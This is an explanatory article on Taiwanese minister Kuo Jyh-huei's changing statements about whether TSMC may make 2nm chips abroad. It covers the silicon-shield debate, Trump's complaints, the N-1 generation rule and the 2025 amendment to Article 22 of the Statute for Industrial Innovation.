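# Taiwan's Economics Minister Kuo Jyh-huei on whether TSMC may make 2nm chips abroad

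## Why were legislators asking whether TSMC would make 2nm chips in Arizona?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and it has always begun making the newest of them in Taiwan. On 5 November 2024 Donald Trump, who had complained for months that Taiwan took the American chip industry, won the US presidential election. Two days later Taiwan's economics minister, Kuo Jyh-huei (also written J.W. Kuo), took questions from a committee of the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament. Legislators worried that Trump's return might force TSMC to make its next generation of chips, 2-nanometre (2nm), in Arizona sooner than it had planned. Kuo replied that Taiwanese rules did not "currently" allow it, according to a Taipei Times report that Nenni reposted in *TSMC cannot make 2nm chips abroad now*. This was the first of several answers he gave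 over the following months.

### TSMC and its process generations

TSMC, founded in 1987, is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. Apple relies on it to manufacture the processors it designs for its phones, and Nvidia relies on it for the artificial intelligence processors it designs. In 2025, TSMC had 534 customers and made 12,682 different products. NBC Connecticut's *Trump accuses Taiwan of stealing U.S. chip industry* (2024) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design AI chips for their own data centres, also depend on TSMC. It cites an estimate by the bank UBS that TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductor output at roughly a fifth, but its share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips (which compute rather than store data) at close to 90–92 per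 cent.

Chipmakers improve their manufacturing in generations called nodes. Node names look like measurements because, as Moore recounts in *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number used to match two dimensions on the chip: the length of a transistor's gate, which controls the current through it, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 per cent. This roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49), so twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon.

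In the mid-1990s the dimensions diverged, and manufacturers kept using the names even though they no longer matched. Transistors of the 130nm node had 70nm gates. Intel's 22nm node of 2011 had 26nm gates and a half-distance between wires of 40nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who leads an industry effort to replace the node number, told Moore that by then it had "absolutely no meaning". For the 2nm generation, a 2021 industry roadmap projected about 45nm between neighbouring gates and 20nm between neighbouring wires. So "2nm", or N2 in TSMC's own labelling, means "the generation after 3nm" and doesn't imply that anything on the chip is two nanometres wide. The manufacturer picks the names, which matters when a government's rule counts generations.

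The 2nm name does reflect a real improvement. N2 uses a new transistor design, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* gives TSMC's targets relative to an enhanced version of its 3nm process: 10–15 per cent more speed at the same power, or 25–30 per cent less power at the same speed, with about 15 per cent more transistors in a given area. Lower power gives phones longer battery life. It also lets data centres full of AI processors do more work with the same electricity supply, which matters because power and heat limit how much computing fits in a building. Phone and data-centre customers are the first to use a new node. TSMC reported in 2024 that its 3nm chips were going into smartphones and high-performance computing, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) expected N2 to serve the same markets, with server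 processors from AMD and chips from Apple.

When legislators questioned Kuo, no TSMC factory was yet making 2nm chips in quantity for customers. TSMC says volume production (making chips for customers rather than in trial runs) began in 2020 for 5nm, 2022 for 3nm and the last quarter of 2025 for 2nm. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) reported that 2nm production began in the southern Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung.

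By late 2024 TSMC was also expanding abroad, in older processes. Its first new factory, or fab, in Arizona was about to step up production of 4nm chips, a refinement of the 5nm generation. It had a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and had broken ground in Dresden, Germany, on a plant for the far older 28nm-to-12nm processes that carmakers use. Governments wanted these fabs because a chip shortage during the pandemic had held up car production. An editorial on the expansion, Taipei Times (2023), cited TSMC's forecast that in about five years some 20 per cent of its capacity at 28nm and below would be overseas. It also reassured readers that the 2nm chips would come from Taiwan.

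### The silicon shield and the fear of hollowing out

Readers needed reassuring because many Taiwanese believe that the fabs help to keep them safe from China, which claims the island and has not renounced force. The journalist Craig Addison (2000) gave this belief its name in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, well before TSMC reached its present position. He noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He argued that China's leaders would think hard before attacking, because an attack would cut off suppliers to IBM, Dell and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. He also thought that the United States, which had never promised to fight for Taiwan, would very probably do so, much as Kuwait's oil had helped to draw it into the Gulf War.

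Addison's main historical example was the crisis of 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait and Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups. That is evidence that the United States would act, but weak evidence that hardware was the reason. The meaning of "silicon" has also changed since. Jeremy Chiang, a foreign policy and technology researcher who read Addison's manuscript, says in *‘Silicon Shield’*, a United States Institute of Peace podcast episode, that Addison had in mind a "Republic of Computers" and not TSMC. The 2000 article does name TSMC, but in a list with the computer makers Acer and Quanta.

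The present-day version depends on one company, TSMC. In it, China holds back because its economy needs TSMC's chips, and Taiwan's friends come to its aid because they need them too. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made part of this case in the summer of 2022, when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's fabs "non-operable" and bring economic turmoil to both sides. Taipei Times (2022) took this as an argument for deterrence. A year later Liu sounded much less sure, telling the New York Times that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade nor stop it from invading.

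Chen Chien-pang, a former TSMC vice-president, would like Taiwanese people to stop using the term. He said in a 2025 radio interview that TSMC could never use it, because its senior managers had always been determined not to let anyone push the company to the front line of a chip war. 紀 and 張 wrote up the interview in *台積電赴美建廠,技術外流?* (roughly, "TSMC builds fabs in America: is the technology leaking out?"). Chen also repeated the line that China would neither invade nor hold back because of semiconductors, but credited it to Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister.

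Other critics think the shield could invite an attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that if TSMC's chips keep American AI ahead, China would gain more from attacking Taiwan, because it could seize or wreck the fabs. That argument has grown stronger as AI has become more important. The dispute is hard to settle from experience. China has not invaded, but either the shield or fear of the American navy could explain that.

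People in Taiwan took the shield seriously, and concluded that if having the best fabs on the island protects it, each advanced fab built elsewhere, including in Arizona, takes away some of that protection. They also feared economic damage. Taiwanese commentators speak of "hollowing out", meaning that factories leave, engineers and suppliers follow, and little of the industry remains. The semiconductor industry accounts for about 15 per cent of Taiwan's economic output, according to Asia Times.

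The government's standard answer was that the most advanced processes and the research centres would stay in Taiwan. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, made that promise in late November 2024 in response to worries about hollowing-out, as TechNode's *TSMC considers overseas 2nm production after 2025* (2024) reported. Chen gave a more practical answer, that a new process takes between six months and two years to become stable inside TSMC, and nobody there would dare ship it to America before then because it would cause a disaster. Chen compared the foreign fabs to the branch temples that a famous Taiwanese temple founds with copies of its deity, which must return regularly to the mother temple to renew their power.

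Some writers even deny that fabs abroad weaken the shield. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that Taiwan's leverage comes from its companies' abilities, wherever they operate, and that the United States has more reason to prevent a disruption if its own production lines depend on Taiwanese chipmaking. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* likewise suggests that joint work on AI chips could reinforce the shield. But if American plants could one day run and develop new processes without Taiwan, the older worry would return in full. That is why the debate in Taiwan focuses much more on the newest node than on how many fabs TSMC builds overseas.

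### Trump's complaint

In a Bloomberg Businessweek interview published in July 2024, Trump said "Taiwan should pay us for defense" and compared the United States to an insurance company. He said the Taiwanese "took all of our chip business" and were "immensely wealthy". ABC News' *Trump says Taiwan should pay more for defense* reports that he also called the chip industry "the apple of President Xi's eye" and suggested that it was the reason China had not taken the island. Trump accepted something close to the shield theory but resented the United States paying for Taiwan's defense.

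Trump also distrusted the fabs TSMC was already building in the United States. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in America, TSMC was due to receive $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. Trump predicted that the Taiwanese would take the money, build the fabs and then "bring it back to their country", NBC New York reported.

In late October, less than two weeks before the presidential election, Trump returned to the subject on Joe Rogan's podcast. He said Taiwan "stole our chip business" and wanted protection without paying for it. This time he also proposed tariffs. Data Center Dynamics' *Trump bashes CHIPS Act* reports that he called subsidies a waste and said "all you had to do is charge them tariffs", because a tax on imported chips would bring factories to America, as he said it had with cars. TSMC's shares fell 4.3 per cent on the next trading day.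 They had fallen by more than 10 per cent in a week after his remarks in the summer.

The accusation of theft is weak. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon called it "ridiculous" in the NBC Connecticut report. In September, Kuo told reporters in Taipei that American companies commission the chips and still earn the highest gross margins, and that Trump "might have some misunderstanding" (Lee, 2024, *Taiwan says Trump ‘might have some misunderstanding’*). Premier Cho Jung-tai, the head of Taiwan's cabinet, also criticised the charge a week before the election, according to Taiwan News. But there is a grievance behind the accusation, because Taiwan and South Korea did take over much of the manufacturing that the United States once had, with the help of generous state subsidies.

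It was also doubtful that tariffs would have the effect Trump wanted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, responded that a new fab costs between $18 billion and $27 billion and that no tariff could make up for breaking up supply chains. But legislators in Taipei could worry about the policy even if they thought it unwise, because a tariff on chips from Taiwan would give TSMC's customers a reason to ask for chips from Arizona, and the chips those customers would soon want most were 2nm. Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice-president who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor association, was calmer, saying on the day Kuo spoke that past American elections had not much affected the partnership and that only details might change.

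### The minister and his questioners

Kuo, who was born in 1953, co-founded Topco Scientific, a supplier to the semiconductor industry. He was not a career politician and belonged to no party when he became economics minister on 20 May 2024. He left office around 1 September 2025, citing his health. His ministry promotes Taiwanese industry and also approves or refuses large investments abroad. Kuo already supported companies expanding overseas before he took office, when he announced plans for Taiwanese-run science parks in countries such as the United States, Mexico and Japan. In the September conversation in which he answered Trump, he also described a business park for Taiwanese firms on the Japanese island of Kyushu.

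Kuo served in a Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) government. The DPP has held the presidency since 2016, with Lai Ching-te as president from May 2024. It insists on Taiwan's separateness from China and leans towards Washington, while the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), favours warmer relations with Beijing. In the January 2024 elections the DPP kept the presidency but lost its majority in the Legislative Yuan, where the KMT became the largest party with 52 of the 113 seats to the DPP's 51. TSMC's move abroad was already an issue in that campaign. *‘Sacred mountain’ TSMC becomes a flash point in Taiwan’s election* (Lim, 2024) reported that the opposition blamed tension with China for pushing the company overseas. The nickname refers to the idea that TSMC protects the island. A KMT legislator could therefore use a question about Arizona to suggest that the DPP was giving TSMC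 away, and a minister had good reason to say that the company's most advanced technology was staying in Taiwan.

Taiwan's ministers, who are not members of parliament, report to its full sessions and committees and take questions there. Legislators of all parties get a few minutes each, and the minister answers on the spot. The exchanges are quick and often combative, and newspapers build stories on a phrase. Three weeks after Kuo's first remark, the KMT legislator Ko Ju-chun asked Wu Cheng-wen whether 2nm production would start in the United States three years after it started in Taiwan, which would mean 2028. Wu said "more or less", and Focus Taiwan used those words in its headline, *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024).

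## What did Kuo say, and did his position change?

### November 2024: "currently"

Kuo told the Economics Committee on 7 November that "TSMC cannot produce 2-nanometer chips overseas currently" because Taiwan had regulations to protect its own technologies. He added that TSMC planned to make them abroad in the future, but that "its core technology will stay in Taiwan". Many foreign readers remembered only the first statement. According to the newspaper report that Nenni reposted, the regulations require a chipmaker's foreign fabs to stay at least one generation behind its fabs at home, a requirement Taiwanese officials call the N-1 rule. The report's quotes from Kuo don't mention a specific law or number of generations.

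Much therefore depended on the word "currently", and members of the SemiWiki forum, where Nenni posted the report, disagreed about how to read it. One thought that the date "may be up for negotiation". Another replied that the United States would get 2nm only once Taiwan had the node after it, and that foreign fabs would always be behind. Kuo's sentence allows either reading. It was also true whatever the regulations required, because volume production of 2nm chips had not begun even in Taiwan.

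On 20 November lawmakers raised doubts about TSMC's foreign projects and asked Kuo where the 2nm plants would go. This time he said that TSMC was not a charity and would choose a site where it could expect a profit. It would not build a 2nm plant in the United States, he said, unless conditions there were right for a profitable business. Taiwan News, citing Radio Taiwan International, does not report him mentioning regulations. Kuo also reassured the lawmakers that talks about water and electricity supply pointed to roughly one new TSMC plant a year in Taiwan for more than a decade. He said chipmaking was complicated and short of standard operating procedures, which was why 700 engineers had come from the United States for training and 500 to 600 Taiwanese engineers had gone to the United States.

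Kuo's two November answers are compatible, since a company can need a permit for a project and also need the project to be profitable. But in the second answer, he already treated the location of a 2nm fab as TSMC's commercial choice. Two months later, foreign newspapers reported that idea as a change of policy.

Wu Cheng-wen, the science minister, was more specific about timing. In late November he said that whether 2nm production would spread to other democracies could be discussed, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed by Nenni (2024) in *After TSMC's 2nm mass production goes overseas*. TechNode reported that TSMC would first have to move on to its next generation. When Wu gave his "more or less" 2028 answer in parliament, he added that neither TSMC nor the government would discuss an American timetable until 2nm production had begun in Taiwan.

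The question to Wu about a three-year interval reflected local media reports, cited by Focus Taiwan, that his council and Kuo's ministry had agreed on a waiting period. TSMC could take an advanced process abroad only three years after starting mass production of it in Taiwan. For 2nm, this rule would be stricter than N-1. TSMC expected its next process, the 1.6nm-class A16, to enter volume production in the second half of 2026, which would put 2nm one generation behind about two years before the waiting period ended. The Taiwanese press had described both limits within a month, and Kuo had not publicly committed himself to either.

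### January and February 2025: "old-time rules"

Kuo made his best-known remark to reporters on the sidelines of a ministry briefing on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump's inauguration. "Those were old-time rules," he said. "Times have changed." He said private businesses should "make their own business decisions based on their own technological progress". TSMC was building in the United States to serve American customers, he said, because 60 per cent of the world's chip-design companies are there. He added that the basic principle of investing overseas was to make money.

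Kuo said that a 2nm fab in Arizona would cost $28 billion to $30 billion, and that TSMC would weigh building one "cautiously" and would not yield to pressure from the incoming American government.

Taipei Times opened its report by saying that TSMC "would no longer be restricted" from investing in 2nm production in the United States, a paraphrase it attributed to the ministry. In the sentences the paper quotes, Kuo doesn't announce a repeal or name a regulation. The report also leaves out the question he was answering, so it is hard to know what "those" referred to. The quotation follows a description of a two-generation limit (the N-2 rule), which the paper says the government had aimed at China in particular. The November report had described a one-generation limit. Kuo could have meant that the two-generation limit was out of date while still supporting the one-generation limit.

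On 27 February, Kuo spoke to reporters in Taipei about a different concern, American media reports that TSMC was in talks to take a stake in Intel, its struggling American rival. He said that the government would not interfere in TSMC's decisions, and also that a joint venture in any location "needs government permission". In *TSMC needs permission for overseas JV*, reposted from the Taipei Times, he says it "definitely" needs permission.

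Kuo also said that there were no restrictions on making the most advanced chips overseas except in China, that these rules had not changed, and that companies still needed permission before making them in other countries, according to Daily Sabah's *Taiwan says TSMC needs approval for overseas chip ventures*. As background, the article adds that the government had already permitted 2nm production in Arizona, "though not for a couple of years", but it gives no date for the permission and cites no document.

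This statement is the hardest to reconcile with Kuo's others. If the rules limited only China and had not changed, then no regulation prohibited making 2nm chips in Arizona in November, and there was no ban to lift in January. His November answer is consistent with this only if "cannot" meant that TSMC did not yet have permission.

### March 2025: "impossible", then "99.9 percent"

On 3 March, at the White House, Trump and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced that the company would invest another $100 billion in the United States. On the morning of 4 March in Taipei, before a parliamentary session, reporters asked Kuo about an online joke that replaced the character for Taiwan at the start of TSMC's Chinese name with the one for America. Kuo said the worry behind it was unnecessary. According to the financial news site Anue, he said the American fabs mainly served American customers and the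 Japanese fabs served Japan, while Taiwan met the large demand from everywhere else. He added that the investment was too small to move the whole supply chain to the United States. *Economic Minister* (Lu, 2025) reported him as saying that American production in 2028 would not weaken Taiwan's leverage either.

Inside the chamber, opposition legislator Chang Chi-kai pressed officials several times to promise that the most advanced processes would not go to America. BlockTempo reported the exchange in Mandarin. Premier Cho Jung-tai laughed and asked how that could happen the next year, given how long it had taken to build the Taiwanese plant due to start mass production at the end of the current year. Kuo called it "不可能的事" (an impossible thing) and guaranteed that TSMC would not produce 2nm or 1.6nm chips in the United States the next year.

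Chang had asked for a promise with no end date, but Kuo gave him one that covered 2026. TSMC's second Arizona fab, the first that might make 2nm chips, was not due to start until 2028, so the guarantee required nothing of the government. The premier cited the time it takes to build a fab, and neither he nor Kuo is reported to have cited a rule.

Asked whether the ministry's Department of Investment Review might find a problem with the new plan, Kuo said that all overseas investments were subject to review but that approval was 99.9 per cent certain, according to Taipei Times. He gave those odds before the review had begun, so he was evidently not planning to use it to stop the investment. The president's office was more guarded. Its spokesperson, Karen Kuo, said it would help with the deal and also "ensure that the most advanced processes stay in Taiwan".

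The clearest statement of a rule came from Liu Chin-ching, who headed the National Development Council, the government's planning body. On 12 March, KMT legislator Wang Hung-wei asked him whether the N-1 rule that had governed TSMC's investments in China would apply equally to the United States. Liu said that it would: "We must safeguard our latest and most critical technologies." TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reports that Premier Cho backed Liu, saying that N-1 had been a priority in all his discussions with Liu and Kuo. Cho's remark suggests, at second hand, that Kuo supported the rule, less than two weeks after Kuo had told reporters that only China faced restrictions.

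Chang Chia-chun of the KMT asked Kuo himself almost the same question later that month, which was whether the policy that kept Taiwan's most advanced chip technology out of China also covered the United States. This was on a Thursday, probably 20 March, because Taiwan News says an opposition attack on 11 March came the week before. Kuo replied that Taiwan would remain one generation ahead of its investments overseas. He said companies would limit themselves to avoid risk and "will not move their most advanced processes abroad".

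Kuo answered the question by forecasting how companies would behave, whereas Liu had cited a rule. The difference matters if a company ever wants to do otherwise. But in the same session Kuo said that the ministry would not approve TSMC's $100 billion plan if it harmed national security or economic development, or met any of the other grounds for refusal. The ministry, the president's office, the National Security Council and the cabinet were each examining different parts of the plan. His comment about refusing approval made headlines, but it only described a power the ministry already had, and he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the 99.9 per cent.

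Legislators from both main parties also asked Kuo whether he had known about the investment in advance. He said that "all government agencies" had known, but that he had not known the amount and had not been free to speak when reporters asked him on the day. His remarks to the press on 4 March therefore left out some of what he knew, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one phrase of his.

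### A ban, and then a ban lifted

Most readers outside Taiwan saw only two of these statements. Tom's Hardware covered the November remark in *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas* and the January one in *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*, with a subtitle about the country lowering its silicon shield. Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* went further, referring to a "change in law". Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* described Kuo as breaking with policy. Asia Financial's November report at least kept the words "for now".

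Several of these stories rely on the same newspaper, so they don't independently confirm one another. Tom's Hardware, Asia Financial and Data Center Dynamics all credit the Taipei Times for Kuo's words, so they repeat its English translation and its two different explanations of the rule. Both Tom's Hardware articles noted, under their headlines, that TSMC could not open a 2nm fab in Arizona for years.

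Commentators connected Kuo's remarks to Trump. After the November remark, Lo, in *With Trump, it's payback time for Taiwan's chips industry*, wished Taiwan luck in trying to keep its best manufacturing at home and expected Trump to make TSMC choose between handing over assets and paying high tariffs. After Kuo spoke again in January, *Taiwanese government avoids trouble with Trump*, from the German technology site heise online, described a "U-turn" meant to head off retaliation. The article described this as a small concession because TSMC would have newer processes in Taiwan by the time Arizona could make 2nm chips. It noted that Kuo had not mentioned those newer processes.

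The timing and the small sacrifice involved both fit a concession. The article's direct evidence is weaker. It cites Kuo's remark that Trump would be in office for only four years, and so would have limited influence, as a hint of the political calculation behind the new position on chips. But in the Taipei Times report, Kuo makes that remark while discussing tariffs and Taiwan's exporters. It would also be an odd thing for a minister trying to please Trump to say in public, as would his statement at the same briefing that TSMC would not yield to American pressure.

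### The quarrel in parliament

In Taiwan the argument was over the $100 billion investment, not Kuo's wording. On 7 March the KMT cited national security and regional stability in proposing that the cabinet give parliament a special report on the investment, according to TVBS News' *KMT demands report on TSMC's U.S. investment impact* (2025). Four days later Fu Kun-chi, who led the KMT's legislators, confronted Premier Cho in the chamber. Fu said that moving advanced production abroad could weaken the silicon shield, and that TSMC could not go because the people had not approved it.

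Cho mocked Fu by asking whether he represented the central government, as Fu had reportedly claimed to do on a recent trip to Hong Kong. According to Taiwan News, Cho also said that the government could not dictate how private companies operate and that the Department of Investment Review would assess major investments. Cho had the stronger legal argument, since companies apply for approval to the economics ministry, not parliament. Writing in New Bloom magazine, Brian Hioe connected Fu's claim to the KMT's growing tendency to present itself as the creator and rightful steward of TSMC, which was founded while the KMT ruled Taiwan as the only permitted party. Hioe also notes that TSMC expanded in China when a KMT president wanted closer ties with Beijing, within limits the government set on security grounds.

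The governing DPP had already used that history against the KMT at a press conference on 5 March. It accused the KMT of talking Taiwan down, and reminded voters that in 2015, when the head of a Chinese chip group boasted that he would buy TSMC, President Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT had spoken of trusting China. It added that TSMC had built fabs in China, Japan and Germany without becoming a foreign company. That last point is a fair reply to the joke about the company's name, but it does little to answer Fu's worry, because those fabs did not make TSMC's newest chips.

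In a memo the same day, the DPP answered the opposite complaint, that the government had played no part in TSMC's decision. It insisted that the state, as an important shareholder and through its review of investments, takes part in every large project abroad. Six days later, the premier told Fu that the government could not dictate to private firms. Kuo's colleagues, like Kuo, thus claimed both that the state had a say and that the choice was TSMC's, and they emphasized whichever claim answered the accusation they faced.

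### Reversal or loose wording?

The argument that Kuo reversed his position is based on comparing his statements from November and January. In November, he said regulations meant that TSMC "cannot" make 2nm chips abroad. In January, he called the rules "old-time" and said companies should decide. His remark that "times have changed" suggests that the policy had changed, as does the ministry's reported statement that TSMC would "no longer" be restricted.

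But a reversal should have changed something, and it is hard to find anything that changed. Kuo had said in November that 2nm production would eventually go abroad and that profit would decide where. In February he said that the rules had not changed. In March the premier and Liu said that N-1 applied to the United States, and Kuo promised a lead of one generation. From November through March, he expected Taiwan to have 2nm first and Arizona to have it some years later, when TSMC would already be making something newer at home.

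Loose wording explains much of this, but it doesn't fully excuse how Kuo described the law. He called it a bar on making 2nm chips overseas, then out of date, then a restriction on China alone. If he meant only the two-generation limit in January, one of the contradictions disappears, since he could drop that limit and keep N-1. But that reading doesn't explain February, when he reportedly said there were no restrictions at all outside China. It also doesn't fit easily with telling companies to make their own decisions, because N-1 would still stop them from making their most advanced chips abroad.

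The approval power probably explains most of the rest. If TSMC needs the ministry's permission for a large investment, and the ministry nearly always expects to give it, a minister can truthfully tell anxious legislators that the company can't go ahead without approval, and tell reporters a few weeks later that the company decides. Kuo tended to stress the regulations when asked about fears that Trump would coerce TSMC, and the company's freedom when asked about investment. So the policy on 2nm chips seems to have stayed the same from November to March, while Kuo's account of the rules behind it changed more than once.

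## Did Taiwanese law forbid making 2nm chips abroad?

Taiwanese law did not forbid TSMC from making 2nm chips abroad when Kuo told legislators in November 2024 that the company could not do so. TSMC needed the economics ministry's permission to build any large fab abroad, and the ministry could refuse on several broad grounds, but only the rules for China tied permission to how advanced the fab was. Officials later promised to use their discretion to hold fabs in the United States to the same standard, but the legislature did not add that standard to the law when it amended it in 2025.

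### The general rule in November 2024

The general rule on investment abroad was Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, a law mostly about tax credits and industrial parks. Under the version then in force, last amended in June 2023, a company had to get the ministry's approval before investing abroad, unless the sum was NT$1.5 billion or less, in which case it could report the investment afterwards. The article let the ministry set the procedure. It named no countries, industries or chip processes, and it gave no grounds for refusing approval.

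NT$1.5 billion was about US$46 million at the exchange rate Taipei Times used in April 2025. Kuo's estimate of the cost of a 2nm fab in Arizona was at least 600 times as much, so TSMC could not have built one without asking for permission.

Under its own regulations on overseas investment, the ministry could refuse an investment that affected national security, harmed the country's economic development, breached a treaty obligation, infringed intellectual property, involved a serious unresolved labour dispute or damaged Taiwan's image. A translated United Daily News report, which Nenni reposted in *22 Articles of the Industrial Innovation Regulations will be implemented*, lists these grounds and adds that the regulations did not explicitly require N-1 for chip investments in general. TechSpot also found no explicit limit in the earlier rules.

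Kuo was therefore right that Taiwan had regulations to protect its technology, and he could probably have cited national security to refuse a 2nm fab abroad. But the regulations did not ban one. TSMC was free to apply, and the ministry did not have to refuse. Officials told United Daily News that companies faced no penalty for breaking the investment rules.

### The generation limit for China

Investments in China come under a different statute, on relations between people on the two sides of the Taiwan Strait, and a third law covers Hong Kong and Macau. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Rethinking Taiwan's Investment Security Strategy* traces these controls to the 1990s, when many Taiwanese companies were moving to China and the government feared this would hollow out the economy.

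The ministry issued special guidelines for chip fabs in China on 9 August 2002. According to TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China* (2002), an applicant needed approval from an examining group and then an export permit from an expert group. The applicant had to be a Taiwan-based chipmaker that had already invested in a fab at home for 12-inch wafers, then the newest size, and had begun mass production there. Under the guidelines, investments in strategic technologies also go to a Key Technology Task Force, which may include the national security agencies, according to Lee's *Corporate Double Exposure* (2025).

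The government relaxed these rules in 2015. Li's *MOEA eases China investment rule* reported the ministry's plan to let Taiwanese companies wholly own 12-inch fabs in China, which a vice-minister said would help TSMC strengthen its position there. Taiwanese chipmakers could open three such plants in total, with more advanced processes than before. But under the N-1 rule, which originally applied to investment in China, they had to keep their technology in Taiwan at least one generation ahead of what they used in China.

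TSMC soon used the change, applying in December 2015 to build a fab in Nanjing that would process 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC, 2015). The fab was to begin volume production of 16nm chips in the second half of 2018, which left more than two years for TSMC to start newer processes in Taiwan first. TSMC said it would begin the project only after the ministry approved it.

The China rules help sort out the conflicting press accounts of Kuo's remarks. Taipei Times reported a one-generation limit in November and a two-generation limit in January, but neither appears in Article 22. One generation was the limit for China after 2015. The two-generation figure may come from an earlier version of the China rules, since the 2015 change allowed more advanced plants than before. United Daily News, which found no explicit N-1 requirement for chip investments in general, came closest to the legal texts.

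In February 2025, Kuo himself also reportedly said that only China faced restrictions. That described the law more accurately than what he had said in November or January.

### The approvals of June 2024

The general rule gave the ministry so much discretion that the ministry's decisions show more about the policy than the statute does. In June 2024, under Kuo, its Department of Investment Review let TSMC invest another US$10.26 billion in two foreign subsidiaries. Wang reported in *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment* that US$5.26 billion was for a second fab in Kumamoto and US$5 billion for a second fab in Arizona.

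The department reasoned that Taiwan would remain TSMC's main base for technology and manufacturing, and that the company made its most advanced chips there and had its research centre and most of its capacity there. It also expected the investments to help TSMC work with local suppliers and recruit skilled people, which it said would protect the Taiwanese industry's competitiveness in the long run.

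None of these reasons is stated as a number of generations. The point about the most advanced chips comes close to N-1, because a company that always makes its newest chips at home will always make older ones abroad. But the department treated this as one fact about TSMC in favour of approval, alongside others unrelated to nodes, such as where most of its capacity is. A chipmaker could keep its foreign fabs one generation behind and still fail on capacity if it built enough of them.

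The Arizona approval also undercuts the idea that the government was blocking 2nm production there. In April 2024 TSMC told investors that its second Arizona fab would make both 2nm and 3nm chips, with volume production in 2028. The ministry then approved money for that fab five months before Kuo told legislators that regulations prevented TSMC from making 2nm chips abroad. This approval may be the permission that Daily Sabah mentioned without a date. But Wang does not report that the department approved the 2nm process itself, and the department may have intended to review that later.

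### Article 22 after the 2025 amendment

The ministry was already rewriting Article 22 when Kuo first spoke. It published a draft for comment on 5 October 2024, according to a tax bulletin from Deloitte Taiwan. That was a month before Trump's election and five months before TSMC announced its extra $100 billion, so the ministry did not draft the change in response to either. Global Taiwan Institute notes that businesses disliked the amendment at first, and that industry support grew partly out of anxiety about TSMC's $100 billion plan.

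The Legislative Yuan passed the amendment on 18 April 2025 and the president promulgated it on 7 May. Under the promulgated text, a company needs approval in advance if it invests in certain countries or regions, if the investment involves certain industries or technologies, or if the sum reaches a certain amount. The ministry is to define all of these in regulations. It can then refuse an investment in whole or in part, or attach conditions, on any of four grounds:

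- it affects national security;
- it harms the country's economic development;
- it affects the government's compliance with treaties or agreements;
- the company has broken labour law and caused a major dispute that remains unresolved.

These grounds were already in the ministry's regulations. The amendment moved them into the statute and dropped two others, intellectual property and the country's image. The wider coverage makes little difference to TSMC, whose fabs were always far above the old threshold. It has more effect on smaller investments in sensitive fields, which companies used to report only after making them.

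The larger change for TSMC is that if an approved foreign business later meets one of the four grounds, the ministry can order the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment. Under a new Article 67-3, a company that invests without the required approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million, and the ministry can order it to correct, stop or withdraw the investment. A company that misses the deadline in such an order, or ignores conditions or orders attached to an investment, faces a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, which the ministry can impose repeatedly.

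Neither article mentions N-1, semiconductors or nanometres. Premier Cho and officials made the link to N-1. Cho said the government would apply it to TSMC's American investment, and officials told United Daily News that the amended article could serve as the basis for doing so. The newspaper went further and concluded that Article 22 "will require" N-1. TechSpot put the rule "at the heart" of the new measures. In the headline of *Now official*, heise online said that TSMC was not allowed to make cutting-edge chips in the United States, but in the text it described the law as general and expected hardly any practical effect, since TSMC already introduced its newest processes in Taiwan.

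The statute provides a basis for N-1 but does not require a one-generation gap. To approve a newer process in Arizona, the minister only has to decide that the investment does not harm national security or the economy. If the statute required the gap, the minister would have to ask the Legislative Yuan to change the law.

Most of the amended statute took effect on promulgation, but the legislature let the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, decide when Articles 22 and 67-3, which contain these powers, would take effect, according to the legislative history in Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025). The ministry planned to revise the detailed regulations within six months, so the end of 2025 was the earliest likely start. It is unclear whether the cabinet has since set a date. If it has not, the ministry still reviews TSMC's investments under the old article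 and regulations. These also let it refuse investments on grounds of national security or economic harm, but it cannot impose the new fines.

### Small fines and broad criteria

The Global Taiwan Institute doubts that the penalties would deter a large technology company. The highest fine is NT$10 million (about US$307,000), not the figure of just over US$30,000 that the institute gives, which is the maximum for a company's initial failure to seek approval. The institute's criticism still holds, because even the higher fine is roughly a thousandth of one per cent of what Kuo said a 2nm fab in Arizona would cost.

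Taiwan can order a company to withdraw an investment, but it cannot close a factory in Arizona. Under Article 67-3, a company that defies such an order faces the same fines, though the ministry can keep imposing them. TSMC's main reasons to obey are that most of its capacity is in Taiwan, it depends on the government for land, water and electricity there, and the state is an important shareholder. A smaller company with less to lose in Taiwan might find the fines easier to ignore.

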